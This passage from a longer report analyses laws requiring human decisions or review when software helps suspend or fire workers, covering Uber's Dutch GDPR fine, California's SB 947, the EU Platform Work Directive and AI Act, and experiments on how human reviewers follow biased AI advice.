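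Uber gave the drivers more information after they won the appeal, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not fully complied in the cases of two drivers and held it liable for €584,000 in accumulated penalties. The drivers had to return to court to learn why they had lost their accounts. The appeal rulings covered access to data and explanations, but not reopening the accounts.

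### The Dutch regulator's fine on Uber

A separate complaint, from France, led to the largest penalty so far for automated deactivation. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the group objected to poor information for drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions that disconnected them temporarily or permanently. The group added to the complaint in 2021.

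Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead when a company operates across several member states. For Uber, that is the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). It dealt with the complaint in stages, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. Its decision on automated deactivation, dated 17 August 2026, carries a fine of €824.99 million.

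The AP announced the fine on 21 August, but The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported that neither side had published the full decision. The AP's reasoning is therefore known mainly from its own statement, the CNIL's summary and *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, who reviewed the decision. Sterling reports that the violations ran from 2018 to 2022.

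The AP objected to two practices. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. According to CNIL, the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both practices. It also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions.

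Uber denies part of this. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate drivers for suspected fraud without human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did, but the wording is the newspaper's and Uber may have put it differently. Logs showing who closed each account, and what they reviewed before doing so, would be much better evidence, and Uber's appeal may reveal them.

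Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading because that count covers only one year out of about five. It also leaves out the other practice, suspending drivers for suspected fraud, which probably affected many more people. The AP has not published a total.

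The AP based the amount on Uber's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. A much smaller fine might have cost Uber less than employing reviewers for several years, which is a good argument for linking the amount to turnover. But without the full decision, it is hard to judge whether the AP gave enough weight to how many drivers lost work and for how long.

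### No human and a token human

The AP's finding and the 2023 appeal judgment concern different failures. The appeal judges examined permanent deactivations for fraud. Uber said two employees had taken part in those decisions, but the judges found the evidence of a real review too weak. The AP fined Uber for decisions in which it found that nobody took part. In cases of suspected fraud, the CNIL's summary mentions only temporary deactivations, so the fine doesn't appear to settle whether Uber's reviewers did enough before the company permanently removed a suspected fraudster.

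It is easier to prove that nobody was involved in a decision than to prove that a reviewer was only a token. An investigator can check whether anyone was involved by looking for a record of a person handling the case before the account closed. Showing that a reviewer was a token requires finding out what that person knew, how much time they had and whether they ever rejected a recommendation. Companies can respond to the fine by adding a reviewer to each decision, but this will help drivers only if authorities are willing to do the slower work of investigating those reviews.

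According to PPC Land, the AP opened a consultation in March 2025 on draft guidance that would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it. This is close to the standard in the 2018 guidelines.

The treatment of temporary suspensions has changed more sharply. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that an automatic block after a fraud signal had no lasting effect, whereas the Dutch data protection authority (AP) treated Uber's suspensions as decisions that significantly affected drivers because they could not earn while blocked. The cases involved different drivers, and a three-week block affects a driver more than an hour-long one. Even so, the AP's approach better fits the situation of people who are paid by the trip.

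The stricter approach makes it harder to lock an account before checking it, even though doing so can be sensible when a thief may be using the account. Under Article 22, a platform could still argue that a short automatic block is necessary to perform its contract with the real account holder, and then have a person review the case quickly. It would need to explain why the block couldn't wait for a reviewer. That is easier for a login from a stolen phone than for a suspicious detour, where waiting a day would probably lead to a few more inflated fares at worst.

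### What the fine did for the drivers

The fine came six years after the complaint and about four years after the conduct it punished, too late to help a driver who needed work after losing an account in 2020. The money goes to the Dutch state, and none of the published reports mentions an order to reinstate anyone. For the drivers who complained, the most direct result so far is the AP's official finding that Uber broke the law.

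Later drivers may have gained more. According to PPC Land, the AP said Uber has stopped the practice, and Uber says its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The AP says the violations ended in 2022, before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused the change. Uber may have been responding to the French complaint, the Amsterdam lawsuits or the investigation, or it may have had its own reasons. Published accounts of the fine don't include deactivation rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether reviewers now save accounts that the software would have closed.

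Other platforms now know that automating deactivations can cost hundreds of millions of euros, but this will deter them less if they expect the courts to cut the fine. Uber is appealing it and is still fighting the fines from 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Much of that amount may survive, but a company can put off paying for years.

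The drivers would have to seek compensation in a separate case. Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Sterling that PersonalData.io, the Swiss digital rights group he founded, is preparing a class action against Uber. The group helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions. The GDPR lets people claim damages for violations, and the AP's findings should help the drivers prove a violation. They would still have to prove, several years later, how much each suspension cost them, and Uber could argue that a human reviewer would have suspended many of them anyway.

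### Proposals to change Article 22

The rule that Uber broke may soon be loosened. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a statement that companies may make such decisions only under certain conditions, which resemble today's exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

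EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically, both wordings exclude the same decisions, but the change could matter in court because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a worker can more easily enforce something that the law calls a right.

The change to the contract exception has clearer consequences. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Currently, a regulator can reject a platform's use of this exception on the ground that an employee could have reviewed the deactivation. The change would remove that ground. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment and that human intervention could become a formality.

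Under the proposal, an automated decision would still have to be necessary for the contract in some sense, and workers could still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. But it is hard to see what "necessary" would exclude if a company can meet that test even when a person could have made the decision. Under the accompanying recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation, a company choosing among equally effective automated systems should use the least intrusive one, but that comparison doesn't include using a human reviewer.

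Supporters of the change can point out that a strict reading of "necessary" leaves the contract exception with very little to cover, because a person could make almost any decision at some cost. A company might then appoint a token reviewer to stay outside Article 22, and its workers would lose the safeguards that come with an openly automated decision. A wider exception could encourage companies to admit that software decides and to offer a proper review afterwards. But for someone who has just lost an income, a review after the firing is much less useful than one before it.

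PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different if the Commission's text had already been law. Uber would have had a better argument that its automated suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. The AP could still have fined Uber for failing to inform the drivers, and could have examined whether they had a real chance to contest the decisions. The outcome might have depended less on whether a person acted before the suspension and more on how Uber handled complaints.

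The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must both agree to the Commission's proposal. The Council moved away from the rewrite early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept Article 22's prohibition with limited exceptions and its wording as a right.

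The same note nevertheless kept the looser reading of "necessary", moving it into a recital that says a company may automate a decision even though a human could make it. The recital was still there in the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and most of these cases would depend on what "necessary" means. Platforms could therefore get much of what the Commission offered them with little visible change to Article 22.

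The member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention automated decisions. The June draft is therefore the best available guide to the Council's view of Article 22, though the wording may have changed over the summer.

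Parliament has not yet settled its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserved an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should agree its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the current Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling continue to apply.

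If Article 22 of the GDPR were loosened, the Platform Work Directive would still require a human to decide whether to fire a platform worker, but employees in ordinary warehouses and offices would depend more on how courts interpret the word "necessary".

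## Which laws require a person to decide or check a firing?

California and the European Union have both passed laws that require a person to be involved when software helps to fire a worker. California's SB 947 lets an employer rely mainly on software if a person then corroborates the result, while the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the decision. Few workers can use either law yet, because SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and most EU countries missed the December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

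### What SB 947 requires of an employer

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It was one of four workplace AI laws he signed that day, including one on layoff notices, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 covers public and private employers of any size. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first such law in the United States.

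Under SB 947, an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relied on an automated decision system (ADS). It may not rely "solely" on an ADS to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, the law requires no corroboration and no notice. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so employers must judge for themselves whether they rely on the output enough for these duties to apply.

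Suppose a warehouse's software scores a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal. If the manager intends to follow the recommendation, someone must first corroborate it. The statute lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the packer's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of what to look at, but doesn't require any particular one. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it to make the decision.

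This last rule stops the employer from using the output, but because California is an at-will state, the warehouse could still dismiss the packer without using it. If the state challenged the dismissal, the warehouse would have to explain what it had relied on instead of the discredited score.

When the employer tells the packer about the dismissal, it must also send a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer primarily relied on an ADS and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and mention the ban on retaliation, but it doesn't have to give the reason for the dismissal. If the employee asks for more, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used, but the statute sets no deadline for the answer. The statute also doesn't require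 anyone to reconsider the decision.

The law covers many ordinary tools. A general-purpose chatbot probably counts as an ADS if a manager asks it which of two employees to dismiss, because the definition includes AI whose recommendations are used to assist a human decision. Even with a human check, employers may not use an ADS to infer an employee's race, disability or other protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

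A union contract can waive all of SB 947. The contract must do so explicitly, set wages and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that protection or set a minimum for it. A strong union could use the waiver to win something better, such as a hearing before any dismissal, while a weak one might accept a vague promise in exchange for a pay rise. The law also exempts some uses of automated decision systems that federal law or contracts require in aircraft development and defence.

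### Proving a violation

Under SB 947, once somebody has shown that the employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly expected Uber to explain what its reviewers in Kraków had done. An employer that expects to have to prove its case has good reason to record who checked each firing and what they looked at.

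A drafting mistake may weaken the rule. The burden shifts when someone shows that the employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The final amendments removed deactivation from the law's main duties, and the drafters probably meant to write "termination". An employer could therefore argue that the burden never shifts in a dismissal case, though a court may well reject this because the same sentence later mentions a "disciplinary or termination decision".

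These rules matter only if someone finds out that the employer used software. The employer must send a notice only if it primarily relied on an ADS. If it believes, or merely claims, that the manager decided independently, it sends no notice, and the employee may never suspect that a score was involved. As a result, the employees who most need the burden of proof to shift are the least likely to know they have a case.

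Employees can't sue under SB 947 themselves. The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or go to court, and the attorney general and local prosecutors can also bring cases. The law firm CDF Labor Law believes the commissioner's remedies include reinstatement (*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). Reinstatement would help a dismissed worker more than a fine would, but only if the commissioner takes up the case. The June draft required the commissioner to enforce the law, but the final text says the commissioner "may" do so.

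The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had been in California, and each of its roughly 300 productivity dismissals had broken the law once, the penalties would have totaled about $150,000. A large employer might pay more than that for one year of careful reviews. Public authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, so a serious case could cost much more.

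### What the bill lost on the way

SB 947 is McNerney's second attempt. His earlier bill, *SB 7* (California Legislature, 2025), would have required employers to notify all workers foreseeably affected by an ADS that it was in use. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, he criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as an ADS's main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good staff.

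The new bill dropped the advance notice, but its March 2026 draft was otherwise ambitious. Legislators then narrowed it in several rounds.

| | Draft of 26 March 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| When a person must check | The ADS assists the decision | The employer "primarily relies" on the ADS |
| The reviewer's task | Investigate independently and compile evidence | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the system's own data |
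| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or main input | No limit |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned | Banned only as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data, with the output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |
| Who can sue | Workers, their unions and public authorities | Public authorities |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once somebody shows ADS use |

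In April, McNerney agreed to replace "assist" with "primarily relies", according to the Senate privacy committee's analysis. In early June, the bill still included workers' right to sue and the limit on customer ratings, as the Assembly labor committee's analysis shows, but both were gone by the time the privacy committee met on 23 June. The largest rewrite came on 21 August, ten days before the final vote, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). That amendment, which CalMatters publishes with the deleted words visible, removed the independent investigation, the copy of the data and the word "worker", which had included contractors. It also added the rule on the burden of proof, the one clear gain for employees in the rewrite.

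Losing the copy of the data makes a dismissal harder to contest. The packer might notice from the records that half of the slow hours fell on the day the scanner broke, but a description might reveal only that the system used scan rates and idle time from March to May. The California Chamber of Commerce had accepted that workers should get an explanation but objected to handing over raw data and outputs from proprietary systems, and the legislature largely adopted that position.

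The change on customer ratings also means that angry customers could be the source of both a worker's score and the evidence that confirms it. Under SB 947, an employer may use software that ranks staff on ratings alone, and the reviewer may then consult online customer reviews as supporting evidence. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly for automatically deactivating drivers with low ratings. The Chamber's point that customers often see things a supervisor doesn't is true of a waiter who is rude when the manager is out, but a customer who has waited an hour for food may also give the waiter one star for the kitchen's mistake.

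### Checking a score against its own data

The August rewrite changed the reviewer's job from conducting "an independent investigation" to corroborating the decision. The reviewer may use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, so an employer can apparently comply by having someone look again at the same records the software used.

Going back to the original data is a good check when the data is sound but the software has misread it. The van cameras recorded the road correctly, but the software misinterpreted the footage and penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would probably see the other car and reject the penalty.

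The check is much weaker if the data is wrong or leaves something out. Xsolla's scores omitted the tools programmers use to write code. A reviewer who opened the chat and email records behind a low score would find that the programmer had been quiet, and could corroborate the score in good faith. The statute forbids using an output that the reviewer has found "incomplete", but it doesn't require the reviewer to look for missing information.

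The Senate privacy committee also cites the case of a man named Diallo, who was eight months into a three-year contract in Los Angeles when his entry pass stopped working. His former manager had been laid off and had not renewed the contract in a new computer system, which then flagged Diallo as an ex-employee and sent orders to disable his accounts and escort him from the building. His current manager and a director both knew something was wrong but couldn't stop it. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

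A reviewer checking Diallo's dismissal against the system's own records would have found an expired contract and upheld the mistaken dismissal, whereas a phone call to his manager would have exposed the mistake. The committee used his case to show why the state needed SB 947, but the bill might not apply to a case like his. Its definition of an ADS requires a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and excludes databases and the tools that control logins, so software that follows a fixed rule when a contract date passes may not qualify.

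CDF Labor Law tells its clients that a manager or HR employee will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is stricter than the statute, which lists these sources as options. The firm also recommends using a trained reviewer and documenting each review. A cautious employer will probably follow this advice because it carries the burden of proof, and a review that only rechecked the same spreadsheet would be awkward to defend in court. But an employer that wants to spend as little as possible could reasonably argue that the spreadsheet is enough.

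SB 947 also doesn't require anyone to ask the employee what happened, which would often be the cheapest way to get information from outside the system. Amazon's warehouse managers asked workers about gaps in their scanning for this reason. A duty to ask the employee about the main accusation before a dismissal would have replaced part of what the independent investigation offered, at much lower cost.

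### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that employers were handing decisions about people's livelihoods to systems that make mistakes and can discriminate. It wanted "human oversight and independent corroboration", but oversight is the only one of these that the final law clearly provides. The federation still celebrated the signing. In its statement, California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), its president, Lorena Gonzalez, called the four bills the beginning of guardrails on AI at work and added that "there is clearly still work to be done". This seems fair, since a rule against relying solely on software will stop the crudest automated dismissals, and the federation can try to restore the rest later.

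The manufacturers' association made the most practical objection to the earlier drafts. It said that a small firm can easily investigate one decision, but a manufacturer with thousands of workers gets routine flags about attendance and productivity, and its HR staff would have to repeat the software's work. For some flags this is convincing. If the badge reader recorded that someone arrived late on nine days, the badge records are the main evidence, and compiling a separate file would add little. But the records don't show whether the employee's supervisor had agreed to a later start. Dismissals are also much rarer than flags, so an employer could reserve the fuller check for them.

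The Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that even the smallest employers would face compliance costs and lawsuits over small mistakes. Removing workers' right to sue addressed much of the concern about lawsuits, but the Chamber remained opposed. Local governments worried that public hospitals, which may use software to detect drug theft by staff, would face extra work whenever a flag led to discipline. Such a flag can end a nurse's career, so it is a poor example of a decision that needs less checking. Hospitals have a stronger argument that they may need to act quickly to keep a suspected thief away from the drugs while they investigate.

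In an August letter to McNerney, Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, objected that the bill doesn't explain when reliance on an output becomes "primary". The criticism is fair, and the vagueness may hurt employees more than employers. A careful company will treat doubtful cases as covered, but a less careful one will tell its managers to write that they considered the score "among other factors" and will send no notices.

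### California's privacy rules

The alliance mainly objected that California already had rules on automated decisions. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations for businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, which also protects employees' data. Covered businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including suspension and termination, must comply from 1 January 2027, six months before SB 947 takes effect.

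These regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. According to the alliance's letter, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen does not meet these requirements, even if they understand the output.

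This definition describes a real review better than anything in SB 947, but it is used to decide which businesses must follow these rules on automated decisions. A business whose reviewers meet the definition is exempt. Any other business must tell people in advance how it will use the technology, and must generally let them either opt out or appeal to a person who considers what they submit and has the authority to change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR works in much the same way, and it gives businesses the same incentive to exaggerate the reviewer's role.

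Earlier drafts of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. Commenters warned the agency that without this wording, employers could rely heavily on software while keeping a human reviewer in name only. The agency still chose the narrower definition, partly to make the rules simpler for businesses. The Business Software Alliance argued that the agency had made this choice carefully and that the state should see how the definition works before passing another law. Newsom had made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 7.

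But SB 947 covers the situation that the agency left out. If a competent manager studies a score, checks other records and then follows the score, the privacy rules on automated decisions don't apply, but SB 947 still requires corroboration and a notice if the manager relied mainly on the score. A business that wants to stay outside the privacy rules needs a reviewer who looks at relevant information besides the output, and that review will also help it prove corroboration under SB 947.

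Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have prohibited employers from using automated systems that discriminate and required them to keep the data from those systems for four years, according to the alliance. Without those records, an investigator would struggle to reconstruct what a reviewer saw when approving a dismissal.

### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any decision of equivalent detriment, "be taken by a human being". This applies however much the platform relies on software, so it can't avoid the rule by arguing that a score was only one factor.

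Article 10 of the directive contains no exception for emergencies. Suppose a platform's software detects at two in the morning that somebody has probably stolen a courier's account. Article 22 of the GDPR might allow a short automatic block, but the directive appears to require a person to order the suspension. The platform could argue that it is only refusing a suspicious login, not suspending the courier. If courts reject that argument, software alone will not be able to lock couriers out, but large platforms will need someone on duty all night, and smaller ones may find the rule expensive.

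The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. SB 947 has no comparable rule for its reviewers. Such protection is valuable because a reviewer who rejects many flags takes up the company's time and may seem difficult. If rejecting flags also lowers the reviewer's own software-generated productivity score, the reviewer is safer approving every flag.

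These requirements apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the systems. Article 10(5) doesn't specify what the person who makes a particular decision must know, or what evidence they must examine. A platform could hire well-trained overseers who study a sample of cases every two years, while clerks with little training approve the daily suspensions. Courts would have to decide whether those clerks really "take" the decisions. In a case under a different law, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal objected to a "purely symbolic" human role, which suggests how a court might rule.

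The overseers' evaluations could still affect individual cases over time. Platforms must carry one out at least every two years, involve workers' representatives, and share the results with those representatives. If an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further infringements, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. In the case of the courier and the car park, an evaluation could reveal that one restaurant's location was producing dozens of false flags, a pattern that a clerk who sees one case at a time might never notice.

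Article 11 gives workers far more information than SB 947 does. They can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. The platform must also give written reasons for any restriction, suspension or termination by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker has not asked for them. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in advance the grounds on which they can lose an account and the main parameters the automated systems use.

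A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. SB 947 requires a human check only before the dismissal, and a Californian employee whose employer corroborated a mistake has no right to a further review.

Fines for breaking the directive's rules on algorithmic management can be as high as those under the GDPR. The actual amounts will depend on national authorities, but no large platform could treat such a fine as a routine expense, as it could $500.

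### Most countries missed the deadline

Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. One day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

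According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about half of the remaining countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but such cases usually take years. Stawiska also reports that unions have warned that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws as they adopt the directive.

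The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law puts it into effect. Hungary is among the countries that missed the deadline. If software alone closes a courier's account in Budapest, the courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and Hungarian courts should interpret national law in line with the directive where they can. But the courier probably can't demand written reasons on the day of the lockout or a review within two weeks. No one can yet tell whether the human-decision rule changes how many accounts platforms close.

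### European workers outside the platforms

The directive doesn't help a warehouse or office employee. The closest EU law is the AI Act, which classifies AI systems used to decide on promotion or termination, or to monitor and evaluate workers, as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

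The AI Act doesn't require a person to decide on dismissals. National Law Review notes that the directive goes further on this point. Under the AI Act, an employer could let a high-risk system issue dismissals while a trained employee monitors it and can step in, similar to the system Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore. Article 22 of the GDPR would still limit this practice.

The AI Act's duties for employment systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them after developers complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay set 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date. Employees will go without these protections for more than a year longer.

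The EU may eventually extend rules like the directive's to all workers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would do this. The Commission presents guidance on the subject in *Future of Work in Europe*. Guidance could help well-meaning employers, but a dismissed employee can't enforce it. A binding law would also close the gap in protection between platform workers and other employees.

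### The rules compared

Suppose software flags a delivery driver for fraud, and a clerk looks at the score for ten seconds and approves the dismissal. SB 947 protects the driver only if the driver is an employee. In that case, the employer has broken the law because it relied mainly on the score and nobody corroborated it. If the clerk had also opened the trip log the software used to calculate the score, the employer might have complied.

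Under California's privacy rules, the clerk's glance doesn't count as human involvement, so the driver should have received advance notice and either a way to opt out or a proper appeal. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the dismissal is probably a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. The clerk's role is more open to argument under the Platform Work Directive, because a person formally made the decision, but the driver would at least get written reasons and could demand a review.

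| | Who is covered | When the human acts | What the human must know | Sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employees in California, unless a union contract waives the law | Before the employer uses an output it primarily relies on | Enough to corroborate the output, possibly from the same data | $500 per violation; damages and other court remedies possible | 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy rules | People whose data a business covered by the state's privacy act uses for significant decisions | Before the decision, or on appeal | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Fines under the privacy act | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
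| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers in the EU, with some limits for the self-employed | At the decision, and again on request | Not specified for the person who decides; overseers need competence, training and authority | National penalties; fines up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Due 2 December 2026; four states on time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone in the EU, whatever their contract | Before the decision, or afterwards if an exception applies | All the relevant data, under the 2018 guidelines | Fines up to 4% of worldwide turnover | May 2018 |
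| EU AI Act | Workers subject to high-risk AI systems | While the system is in use | The system's abilities and limits | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Postponed from August 2026; December 2027 at the latest under the Commission's proposal |

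## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Laws in California and the European Union rely on a person to notice when software has flagged the wrong worker. Researchers have tested people on similar tasks in hiring, lending, welfare advice and the courts. Reviewers sometimes trusted the software too much and sometimes too little, and in most of these experiments they had trouble telling whether the software's advice was good.

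*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI code auditing, summarizes research on two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk closes an honest courier's account because the software flagged it for fraud. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Rules on firing are mainly meant to prevent errors of commission.

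People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Such a reviewer might clear a courier who really had lent their account to a stranger. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software is therefore not necessarily a good one.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment with professionals in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers first paid 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy to add up numbers and play a game about repaying money. They used the results to train software to predict how well a job or loan applicant would perform. A "generic" version took gender and nationality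 into account, and a "fair" version left them out.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no help, some saw the fair software's advice and some saw the generic software's. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Professionals without software tended to favour women. Those advised by the generic software, whose recommendations strongly favoured men, favoured men instead. The fair software removed the gender preference but not the preference for Germans. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that the generic version could lead them to discriminate.

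Participants didn't follow either version of the software very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore described the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. Their scepticism gave applicants little protection because they were equally sceptical of both versions.

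In the United States, participants followed biased AI advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), recruited 575 people online to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, and 528 gave usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were suitable and about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded rounds in which participants picked that person. They also discarded some early rounds in which the AI had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions, which left 1,526 rounds for analysis.

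For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a more moderate bias, modelled on real AI systems, participants' choices matched the AI's preferences almost exactly. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still often moved towards them.

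Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap. In the American experiment, the four good candidates did not differ in any important way, so participants used the AI's advice as a tiebreaker. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and many of the professionals had firm views about which of these mattered. But human judgement did not reliably filter out the software's bias in either experiment.

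### From hiring to firing

We can't use the percentages from these experiments to estimate how often a reviewer would approve a wrongful dismissal. Someone who shortlists the AI's favourite from four equally good candidates hasn't made a factual mistake, but a fraud flag is usually right or wrong, and a reviewer can often find out which. A supervisor may also have worked with the accused person for years, while a recruiter usually knows only a CV. Both differences could make people better at reviewing dismissals.

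Other differences suggest the opposite. A platform employee who reviews deactivations in a distant office is much like the American participants, because both judge strangers from a screen in a few minutes. The reviewer may also worry more about keeping a thief than about removing an honest courier, since customers and managers will complain about the thief. The hiring studies are best read as a warning that a person's presence doesn't guarantee a correction. Studies of welfare and unemployment cases give a better idea of how reviewers handle questions of fact.

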